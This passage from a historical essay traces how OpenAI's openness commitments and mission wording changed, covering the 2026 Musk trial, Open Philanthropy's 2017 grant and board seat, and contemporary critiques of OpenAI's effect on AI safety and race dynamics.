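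The first reading describes the founders' intentions better, and the second describes what the public could have known in December 2015. Brockman's answers for Wired make it hard to argue that OpenAI was hiding the exceptions, but they came more than three months after the launch. The stronger criticism is that people who joined or supported OpenAI because they thought publishing would make AI safer could not have known that its research director defended publishing as a way to hire.

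The founders' fear of concentrated power still appears to have been sincere, because they also expressed it in private, when doing so put their funding at risk. In September 2017, while negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk, their largest donor, that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. But they were objecting to one person's control of a company, which publishing code would not have removed.

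The statement to California in the last row of the table is awkward for OpenAI because it concerned sharing its *plans*. Brockman and Musk had by then been discussing a for-profit company for weeks, and OpenAI did not announce one until March 2019. The wording may have come from older paperwork, since it closely follows the mission statement in OpenAI's 2016 tax return.

### From publishing to withholding

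By 2018 the founders had another reason to publish less. That January, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its current funding. He added that continuing to do research in the open might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. Musk forwarded the note to Sutskever and Brockman and told them Karpathy was right. This argument was about competition, so it would apply to harmless research as much as to dangerous research.

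OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. It was still publishing most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter formally and publicly stated what Sutskever had predicted in his email two years and three months earlier, but it did not mention the commercial reason.

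The first well-known case was GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about it and a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It kept back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abusive messages. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

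This staged release was close to what Brockman had described to Wired, because OpenAI delayed a technology it thought might be dangerous and then shared it. By contrast, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor of 2020, but let outsiders use the model only through a paid online service and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model itself. Musk complained publicly about the licence in September 2020. In October Altman texted him that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the best way to get that money with the least compromise. Musk thought OpenAI looked hypocritical and wrote, "At least change the name."

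By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding much of the science as well. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. In 2016 Sutskever had predicted that OpenAI would become less open, but the only danger he discussed was unsafe AI in the wrong hands. Either reason may lead to the same secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

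### Changes in the official wording

OpenAI had to describe its mission in each tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. The table omits years in which the description did not change.

| Tax year | Mission wording |
|---|---|
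| 2016 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", build AI "as part of a larger community" and "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018 | Drops the sentence about the larger community and open sharing |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces helping the world to build safe AI with a goal to "develop and responsibly deploy" it |
| 2022 | Adds the word "safely" to the aim of building AI that benefits humanity |
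| 2024 | Keeps one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI must have dropped the promise of open sharing after publishing the Charter, since it could not have filed its 2018 return before 2019. The 2021 change also matters because OpenAI stopped describing itself as one contributor among many and began describing itself as the builder.

In Willison's transcriptions of OpenAI's tax returns, the word "safely" first appears in 2022, although the returns mention "safe" AI from 2016 onwards. Fortune (2026), however, wrote that "safely" was in every return before 2024. The 2024 mission statement has neither word and omits the earlier assurance that OpenAI was not constrained by a need for financial return.

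OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that it had had "one mission" since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. Every version of the mission has included benefiting humanity, but how OpenAI proposed to do this has changed a good deal. The original description included open sharing.

The certificate of incorporation changed in the same direction. OpenAI replaced its commitment to "open source" technology with one to "distribute" it, again "when applicable". A company can distribute a product without letting anyone copy it. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, dates the amended certificate to 23 April 2020. In a report on the 2026 trial, Field attributes the later wording to the certificate of December 2015, but the copy that OpenAI filed in California in 2017 has the original commitment to open source.

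### The return of open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They were its first language models since GPT-2 to be open-weight, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters and run or modify the models. OpenAI did not publish the training data. In January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman had written that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

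Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. It did this to estimate what a malicious user might do, since it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the level its safety rules class as high.

OpenAI still kept its most capable models closed in 2026. It tests models for danger before releasing them openly, which is consistent with Brockman's answer to Wired. But Brockman had described secrecy as an exception to normal sharing, and it is now the norm for OpenAI's best models.

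### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI had tried to end the case in January, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused because she thought the evidence was unclear, according to her order, which FindLaw reproduces. Musk claimed he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

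The exhibits made public the October 2015 email about a Safety Board. They also made Musk's claim about open source harder to believe. He testified that he had come up with the name OpenAI, "which means open source". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then showed him the 2015 email about an "ongoing conversation" and his own "Yup" to Sutskever. Savitt asked whether Musk's company xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model Grok. Musk answered, "No, but it will," according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

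OpenAI's lawyers did not claim that it was still open source. They said it had removed the commitment from its certificate to avoid speeding up its competitors' progress, according to the notes on their closing argument in KTVU's *Live updates*. This explanation resembles Karpathy's 2018 argument. KTVU dates the amendment to 2022, two years later than *Not For Private Gain* does.

The trial was a poor place to learn whether OpenAI had been careful about safety. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes the judge telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She did not let Stuart Russell tell the jury that AGI might cause human extinction. Kolter still testified that about 200 people at OpenAI now worked on safety, and that in his experience the company had not put profit first.

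Josh Achiam, a young safety researcher at OpenAI in February 2018, testified about a meeting that month where Musk told the whole staff that he was leaving and would pursue AGI elsewhere. Achiam understood that Musk wanted to build it very fast because he feared what others would do if they got there first. Achiam told him in front of everyone that this sounded unsafe. After a tense exchange, Achiam said, Musk "snapped and called me a jackass". Achiam's colleagues later supported him, and Amodei gave him a golden trophy of a jackass inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

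The story suggests that a junior employee felt able to challenge a co-founder about racing, and that the head of the safety team approved. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under competitive pressure, because Musk was proposing to race from outside OpenAI. Achiam also told the story eight years later, as a witness for OpenAI, in which he held a stake worth more than $50 million.

### What the verdict settled

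On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the alleged breach of trust.

The jury therefore never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether open source was one of its terms, or whether OpenAI had breached that trust. Lawyers on both sides accepted this. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called the decision "technical", and Savitt acknowledged that it left open whether his clients had stayed true to the mission, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

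Molo said there were strong grounds for an appeal, but the judge said that when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even a successful appeal on that point would only reopen the question of what OpenAI had promised Musk. The trial covered three of his dozens of claims, and the others were still pending when it ended.

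## Why did Open Philanthropy give OpenAI $30 million?

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, mainly to get a seat on its board. It believed that the few leading AI laboratories would strongly affect how safely the technology developed, and OpenAI was the one whose board it could join.

The money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Altman had once suggested Moskovitz as one of five people to decide how AGI was used. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended grants to the couple, and their foundation, Good Ventures, lists this one in its records. Open Philanthropy was giving away a little over $100 million a year across all its causes, according to *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, so $30 million was a very large sum for one recipient.

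### The terms

OpenAI was to receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy got no equity. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and began overseeing its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". He also wanted OpenAI to analyse future policy problems and concentrate on high-quality basic research.

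OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this broader grant. Amodei and Christiano could have earned at most about $850,000 between them in 2017, so $10 million restricted to safety research could have paid for a far bigger safety team. Because the grant was general support, OpenAI could just as well spend it on capabilities research.

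Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours (2018) that by default the best thing a funder could do was to find people who already shared its aims and support them "with very few strings attached".

Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing too much of an organisation's budget, because the organisation might come to depend on Open Philanthropy and answer mainly to it. It was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other large donors. But $10 million was 35% of what OpenAI spent in 2017, the year Musk suspended his donations, and the whole grant was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million the non-profit ever raised. OpenAI probably needed the money more than Open Philanthropy expected.

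### Why OpenAI and not a safety organisation

Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work was capabilities research, and this was part of OpenAI's appeal. Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. If it did, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

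Karnofsky expected this partly because machine-learning researchers want jobs at leading laboratories, so safety jobs there would make the subject look like a respectable career. He also argued that governments would turn to the same laboratories for advice in a crisis, and that a laboratory with powerful research of its own has to decide what is too dangerous to share, which a group that works only on safety rarely has to do.

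Open Philanthropy therefore looked for organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. A third company, Vicarious, might also have fitted, but it published much less about its work. DeepMind belonged to Google, and Karnofsky said that a philanthropist's money seldom makes much difference to industry laboratories. OpenAI did the same kind of research as a non-profit, and Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy "jumped at the opportunity".

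Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", though it thought general support would probably do some good too. It also expected to learn about the field and get to know its best researchers. It found planning more than ten years ahead very difficult, so it valued a relationship that might be useful in many different futures more than any single line of research. It accepted that the chance of a very large effect might be small.

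Groups that worked only on safety received much less. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received, for a non-profit that had worked on alignment since before OpenAI was founded.

The weakest part of this reasoning is the assumption that a board seat would bring influence. A director can raise questions and vote, but by 2020 Karnofsky was one of eight directors, and three of the others ran OpenAI. The threat of not renewing the grant also became much weaker in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had the most bargaining power in the first two years, when OpenAI was short of money.

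### The disagreement about spreading AI widely

When OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy disagreed with its account of the risks and how to reduce them, particularly its emphasis on distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy cited the edited launch post, which lacked the word "safely", and the interview with Altman and Musk that Scott Alexander had excerpted. It thought wide distribution might reduce the danger, but might increase it if preventing accidents or misuse required institutions to keep some breakthroughs secure.

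By March 2017, Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements" with OpenAI. It based this on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI mentioned formal processes for keeping some technologies private and also promised not to withhold information "for private benefit".

The founders had already accepted limits on openness in their emails, which supports Open Philanthropy's reading. But the statement gave no date or procedure, and the promise about private benefit did not last, since competition was one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping information about GPT-4 secret.

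Open Philanthropy expected more disagreements, because it thought the two organisations had started from different assumptions. It counted this in favour of the grant, as it hoped that people with shared values and different assumptions would have useful arguments.

### The personal ties

At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who then made up OpenAI's safety team, were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The couple married in August 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky*. The marriage made Karnofsky, one of the two directors overseeing OpenAI's safety work, the brother-in-law of Amodei, who led that work.

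Technical advisers influenced central parts of Open Philanthropy's case for the grant. It chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy also drew on conversations with its advisers to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, and admitted that the organisation had not done "a wonderful job" on the question. Open Philanthropy consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding, but did not explain how much weight it gave their views.

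In the 2018 interview, Karnofsky argued that a funder's most valuable information is often what people will tell only someone they trust, such as who is good at their work. Someone who shares a house with two of a laboratory's researchers probably knows more about it than a stranger could learn from a few visits. Karnofsky also warned that nearly everyone who advises a philanthropist may want money from them at some point, and so may flatter them.

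Such ties make the grant weaker evidence about OpenAI, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an independent funder would back 80% of the laboratories that take safety seriously and 20% of those that do not. Someone who started with even odds that a laboratory took safety seriously would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80% confident that it did after learning that it had won a grant. If friendship and family ties would lead the funder to back 60% of the careless laboratories instead of 20%, that person should be only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57% confident.

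Nobody knows the real numbers, but the direction is clear. Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", but this praise should also carry less weight because OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication. The disclosure was frank and lets readers make these corrections themselves.

Open Philanthropy wanted a seat on OpenAI's board partly because it hoped to change what OpenAI did, so the grant would not have been an endorsement of OpenAI's practices even if it had come from an independent funder.

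### The funder's own tests

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. It listed the questions in advance:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading research groups?
- How closely did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main questions about AI risk?
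- For renewal, was OpenAI a significant positive force for reducing the risk, "and/or" was Open Philanthropy's involvement helping it to become one?

The "and/or" makes the last test easier to pass. Karnofsky confirmed in 2018 that Open Philanthropy would gladly keep supporting OpenAI if it was a good influence, whether or not Open Philanthropy could take any credit for that. This is a sensible rule for deciding on the next donation but a poor test of the first, which Open Philanthropy had justified by what its own involvement would add.

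It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy ever published either kind of review, but later events and comments answer some of the questions. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed that OpenAI remained a leading group. On agreement, Karnofsky said in early 2018 that OpenAI's leaders were "passionately committed to safety" but had "plenty of disagreements with us about exactly what that means". He was optimistic that things would turn out well.

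The question about concrete differences is the most important and has the vaguest answer. Karnofsky thought it inappropriate for a board member to separate his own contribution from OpenAI's. Moskovitz later wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He was not sure what more anyone could legally share, and said it is hard to establish what any one director changed. These points are reasonable, but neither man named a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky, and both had reasons to think well of the grant.

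### How the seat ended

Karnofsky stayed on the board for about a year and a half after the three years were up. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he resigned in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His wife and her brother were starting Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Open Philanthropy, which had disclosed the family connection in 2017, thus lost its director on the board because of it.

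In 2018 Karnofsky said that the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and that he was only filling it. He invited Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, to replace him, according to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*. She worked at a Georgetown University think tank that had started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September, praising her knowledge of AI policy.

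Toner was one of the directors who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and she resigned. In her first long interview about the removal, she accused him of repeated dishonesty, as Hetzner (2024) reported.

### Was it a good grant?

Within weeks, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman published the first well-argued criticism of the grant, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He was answering people who thought the seat was a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of OpenAI's $1 billion. Hoffman argued that if the money was trivial to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He feared that people who later wanted to help with AI safety would see this and conclude that the experts approved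 of OpenAI.

One commenter replied that the $1 billion was only a pledge, so $30 million might be a large share of the cash OpenAI had. OpenAI's later figures show that it was. Hoffman's answer was that, in that case, the grant was substantially enlarging an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous. His dilemma is a good one, although the grant could have done some of both. Other commenters doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and no trouble hiring.

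Moskovitz disputes the charge that the grant sped up AI. He thinks that without it, OpenAI would have gone to investors sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or other donors would have given more. He hopes the grant slowed things down slightly. He says Altman's attitude was closer to "hey would you like to join in on this?" than to selling a seat to close a deal.

Moskovitz also suggested that OpenAI could have drawn on "up to $1B" from its original funders, but most of that money never came, which weakens that part of his defence. His point about an earlier for-profit is stronger, since Brockman was already proposing one in the summer of 2017. If OpenAI had run short of cash, it might have made the change a year or two sooner, or it might have run fewer experiments. The grant's effect on the speed of AI depends on which would have happened, and there is no way to find out.

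Karnofsky later agreed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had contributed to hype and faster progress, and that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He apparently ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones, though that sentence is garbled in the published transcript. He had arranged the grant, and by the time of the interview his wife had co-founded a competitor, Anthropic, which he joined in January 2025.

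Critics see the failed removal of Altman as proof that $30 million bought very little control. Defenders answer that the attempt might have worked, and that a board with nobody worried about safety would never have tried. Some defenders think the real mistake was failing to keep the board seats. The episode is weak evidence either way about the 2017 decision, because its outcome depended on what other directors, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did more than six years later.

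Critics also blame the grant for encouraging people who worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, some of them in capabilities research. Defenders count many of the same hires as a benefit. The grant probably deserves only modest credit or blame for them, since Amodei and Christiano had both joined before it.

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Open Philanthropy made no such disclaimer in 2017, when it said OpenAI's leaders shared its values and paid for a board seat.

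## What did reviewers and critics conclude at the time?

Few outsiders judged OpenAI's safety work separately from its other work in 2016 and 2017. Those who did tended to like particular papers but had doubts about the organisation. The most detailed critic, Benjamin Ross Hoffman, thought OpenAI was making the danger from AI worse.

### Larks's reviews for donors

A writer using the name Larks published long reviews of AI safety organisations in December 2016 and December 2017 to help donors decide where to give. Larks read the papers each organisation had produced over the past year, judged how much they added, and compared this with the organisation's budget. Larks gave more credit to papers that researchers who didn't care about safety would probably never have written. Larks assumed that the first author of a joint paper had done most of the work, and largely ignored blog posts and conferences,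 which are harder to assess.

The method works best for a charity that works only on safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that does mathematical research on alignment, spent about $1.75 million in 2016. OpenAI spent more than six times as much, mostly on capabilities research. Its safety papers would look very expensive if judged against its total spending, but cheap if judged against only the pay of its two safety researchers. Larks made neither comparison, and OpenAI had not yet filed its tax return for that year.

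Larks wrote three sentences about OpenAI in the 2016 review. They said that OpenAI "apparently" had $1 billion pledged and doubted that it was the best place for further donations, though it seemed to be doing "some good work". Larks hoped to write more about it the following year. Larks was advising donors on where money was needed, so the comments are little evidence of how seriously OpenAI took safety. The advice also relied on the $1 billion pledge, and most of that money never arrived.

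The only example of good work in Larks's entry on OpenAI was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Later in the same review, Larks called it arguably the best paper of the year, but wrote that none of the organisations discussed so far, which included OpenAI, had published it. Larks attributed it instead to researchers at Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley, and to Christiano, who had since moved to OpenAI. This attribution is more accurate, although it omits John Schulman, the only author listed under OpenAI. By Larks's own rule about first authors, most of the credit belonged to Google Brain. Without that paper, the entry on OpenAI has no example of safety research. OpenAI's post on the boat race came out about a week too late to be included.

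The longer section never appeared. Larks had less time in 2017 because of a demanding day job, and the second review has no entry for OpenAI. But in that review Larks gave one of the warmest judgments of OpenAI's safety research from these years, calling the paper on learning from human preferences "possibly my favourite paper of the year". The method had worked much better than Larks expected, and Larks was pleased to see OpenAI and DeepMind working together.

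Larks had also changed position on Christiano's wider programme, which tries to build safe systems through repeated rounds of training. Larks had once found it interesting but remote from ordinary machine learning. By the end of 2017 Larks considered it a promising way to bring safety into the mainstream of the field, and counted about 95 papers that addressed problems from *Concrete Problems*. But Larks thought some research, which made existing systems more reliable without helping with the larger dangers, probably brought unsafe human-level AI closer, and declined to name the papers.

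Larks donated to other organisations, mainly MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford) in 2016, and mainly MIRI and the small Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2017. Larks disclosed having once been an intern at MIRI and having friends at several of the organisations. Larks also valued mathematical work that nobody else would do, a standard that favours MIRI over a laboratory whose safety research resembles ordinary machine learning. That makes Larks's praise for the human-preferences paper more telling.

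### Hoffman's case against OpenAI

Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* in early April 2017, just after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. He assumed that people can do something now about the risks of superintelligent AI, and asked whether OpenAI's research was likely to lead to such AI. He thought OpenAI did harm either way.

Hoffman considered what would happen if the research did lead towards superintelligence. In his view, DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work when it got close to something dangerous, but it could no longer do so once OpenAI became a credible competitor. He described how two teams that both care about safety can still make each other careless. One team worries that its rival will release something dangerous, so it skips some safety steps to finish first. The rival trusts itself more than it trusts the other team, sees it rushing,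 and rushes too. This matters most in a hard takeoff. OpenAI also published its results, which helped unknown groups catch up, and some of those groups might do no safety research.

Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would lead nowhere near superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would still draw money, attention and recruits away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the long-term problem, because it was presenting its research as a route to safe AI. Open Philanthropy was already giving OpenAI part of Karnofsky's time as well as its money. Hoffman expected that people newly interested in AI safety would come across OpenAI first and then have trouble finding anyone who worked on the hardest questions.

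He praised the people involved, calling Christiano, a former housemate, one of the most careful and insightful thinkers on AI safety he knew. He thought sharing OpenAI's research could create "a fantastic public good" if the research was nowhere near superintelligence. But he did not see why capabilities research and long-term safety research belonged in the same organisation. He wrote that when he asked people in the field, many tried to make the best case for OpenAI, but none would say they personally thought it had been a good idea as conceived.

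The race argument and the diversion argument rest on opposite assumptions, so they can't both apply in full. Hoffman didn't need them to, because someone who didn't know where OpenAI's research was heading could still conclude that OpenAI did harm if both arguments were sound. A defender had to answer both, or show that OpenAI did enough good in one case to make up for the harm in the other. Hoffman never properly weighed the second possibility. If OpenAI did build superintelligence, it would matter a great deal that Christiano and Amodei worked there, but he counted only how OpenAI's existence affected DeepMind.

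### Was there a race for OpenAI to start?

Several readers told Hoffman that he had misunderstood the field. One pointed out in a comment on his blog that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI laboratories before OpenAI existed. Facebook's laboratory described its aim as building systems with "human level intelligence". Hoffman conceded that DeepMind might be less exceptional than he had thought, and that its head, Demis Hassabis, might simply be good at self-promotion. He added that Open Philanthropy had apparently made the same mistake.

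This reply weakens the race argument without removing it. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of cutting corners, the invented figure used earlier, then adding OpenAI to a world with only DeepMind raises the chance that at least one does so by nine percentage points, from 10% to 19%. With five laboratories already at work, adding OpenAI raises the chance by about six points, from 41% to 47%, so most of the risk exists without it.

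Andrew Schreiber, another commenter, agreed that a race was beginning but blamed AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and it later won sixty games in a row against other professionals. Go matters far more in East Asia than chess does in the West, and Schreiber expected governments there to respond. He mentioned new supercomputers planned in China and Japan. Another reader wrote that the match had been cited as a reason for a Korean AI investment programme. Schreiber offered little evidence for his sweeping claims about Asian attitudes to AI. Though he did not spell this out, his example is awkward for Hoffman because DeepMind, which was supposed to be the laboratory that could take its time, had staged the most famous publicity event in the field.

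Schreiber called OpenAI "a massive boon". He thought that if a race was coming anyway, the best hope was to make progress on safety as fast as possible and give the results to everyone. With an open-source set of safety tests, it might no longer matter who built AGI first.

Christiano also replied, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He agreed that coordination is generally harder among more groups, but thought Hoffman had exaggerated the effect. In his view, a new group with good enough intentions might improve cooperation almost as plausibly as harm it. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would stay out of the field because another competitor makes things worse, all else being equal. If not, Christiano argued, what they actually disagreed about was whether OpenAI would be more committed than the others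 to making AI go well.

That framing is useful because it turns a general claim about numbers into a question about one organisation. It also makes the defence of OpenAI depend on a promise that nobody could check in 2017. Christiano worked at OpenAI, so he was well placed to judge his colleagues but was hardly neutral.

On publishing research, he argued that access to the AI results of 2017 would do little to determine who could later compete in cutting-edge research, and that computing hardware and researchers would matter more. He also argued that competitors who were open with one another might find it easier to cooperate. He accepted that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem, and wished that OpenAI had explained its position differently.

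Other commenters thought OpenAI had already dropped any such promise. One wrote that Sutskever and Brockman had both explicitly said they would not release dangerous work in future, and that OpenAI's website also discussed this. DeepMind published a great deal too, so the two laboratories' policies were not very different in practice. Hoffman gave little weight to reassurance from insiders. OpenAI seemed to him to be promising different things to different people, which he called "strategic ambiguity". Another reader noted that Musk had still made the democratisation of AI one of his main points at a recent conference.

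Both sides had a point. In January 2016, more than a year before he made those remarks, Musk had privately agreed with Sutskever that OpenAI should become less open. Hoffman was right that an outsider could not tell which statements to believe. A promise to withhold dangerous results also addresses only Hoffman's complaint about publishing, since OpenAI could have published nothing and still have been DeepMind's rival.

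The best evidence against the race argument came two months later, in June 2017. A blogger called Aceso Under Glass, a friend of Amodei's, returned to the discussion to point out that OpenAI and DeepMind had just published safety research together, the human-preferences paper. The paper shows that the laboratories' safety researchers could cooperate while their employers competed, but it does not show what either laboratory would do if AGI were close.

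### Did OpenAI divert people from the real problem?

None of these replies addresses the diversion argument, because the number of OpenAI's competitors would not matter if its research had nothing to do with superintelligence.

Jeffrey Ladish argued that safety research gains standing when a strong laboratory does it. He said that whoever eventually builds AGI needs to have taken safety research seriously, and he thought machine-learning researchers would listen to people who had made real advances in their field, a credential MIRI could not offer. Another commenter agreed that MIRI had often struggled to get people to listen, and said the same ideas would be better received coming from Facebook or Google.

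Comments on a copy of the essay posted to the discussion site LessWrong suggest how large the problem was. One person reported that most machine-learning researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi". Another, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, disagreed, saying that colleagues there had debated superintelligence over lunch and took it seriously as a distant problem, but couldn't see how systems that struggled to follow a dialogue would suddenly become dangerous. Both accounts are anecdotes, but if either is accurate, a respected laboratory with its own safety team had something to contribute that MIRI did not.

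Hoffman answered that researchers would have to do safety research, not just repeat its terms. He accepted that OpenAI would make those terms more respectable, but he expected it to water them down, for example by implying that giving everyone access to AI was a safety measure. His worry was fair, because OpenAI's founders had said almost exactly that.

Sarah Constantin took the worry further. She thought Christiano was working on an easier problem than MIRI was. He studied how to control AI systems that learn in known ways, while MIRI wanted guarantees for an AI of any power that could rewrite itself. She saw nothing wrong with starting on the easier problem, but thought OpenAI was so prominent that people might mistake that problem for the whole of AI safety. Researchers had a motive to do so, because if AI safety was basically machine learning, they could work on it without giving up a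 successful career. Constantin expected AI safety to require whole new fields of mathematics or computer science.

Christiano replied that she had MIRI's view backwards. As he understood it, MIRI's researchers thought his approach was aimed at something impossible, not something too easy. He put its chances at "something like 50-50", and argued that people should try the easy approaches thoroughly before rallying everyone behind a very hard one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Christiano's approach was far easier than MIRI's and probably unworkable.

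Whether OpenAI was diverting people therefore depended on whether AGI would resemble the systems that laboratories were already training, which nobody could settle in 2017. Hoffman thought it was more than 50% likely that AGI would be different enough to need a different kind of safety research. If he was wrong, the safety team was working on the right problem and the diversion argument mostly fails. Since then, the most capable systems have come from deep learning, the approach OpenAI was already using, and training on human preferences has become a standard part of making them. That counts against the diversion argument but not against the race argument, which applies if OpenAI's research succeeds.

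In April 2017, Christiano, one of the two members of OpenAI's safety team, agreed that "today OpenAI is not investing much in alignment". Critics could have made more use of this concession.

| Reply to Hoffman | The race argument | The diversion argument |
|---|---|---|
| Other large laboratories already existed | Weakens it: OpenAI added one more competitor to several | No answer |
| AlphaGo did more to start a race | Weakens it: OpenAI was not the main cause | No answer |
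| OpenAI might make cooperation easier | Answers it if OpenAI really was more committed to a good outcome | No answer |
| Senior staff had said they would withhold dangerous results | Answers only the complaint about publishing | No answer |
| Safety work gains standing inside a strong laboratory | A benefit to set against the harm | Answers it if the laboratory does enough of the right research |
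| Alignment research should start from current machine learning | No answer | Answers it if AGI resembles current systems |

### Smaller verdicts from the same discussion

One LessWrong commenter thought that Gym and Universe, OpenAI's free software for training AI systems, had probably made the world "slightly worse" by speeding up progress a little. The same person allowed that OpenAI's growing reputation might make up for this if it used its influence to spread concern about safety. Another commenter described most of OpenAI's published research as tweaks to deep learning, much like the work of Google Brain, Facebook or DeepMind.

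That commenter also claimed that Ian Goodfellow had gone back to Google because people there cared more about the security of deep learning. Someone who had asked Goodfellow in person said he left because most of the colleagues he worked with every day on his method for generating images were at Google, and he was speaking to them by video. This account is second-hand, but it makes his departure poor evidence of how OpenAI treated safety.

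One commenter judged OpenAI favourably, expecting it to affect the distant future mainly through the culture of AI research, and thought this would be "a fairly big positive". The commenter thought its effect on the speed of research could be slightly good or slightly bad, and was not sure that OpenAI was the best use of so much money, but considered that a high standard.

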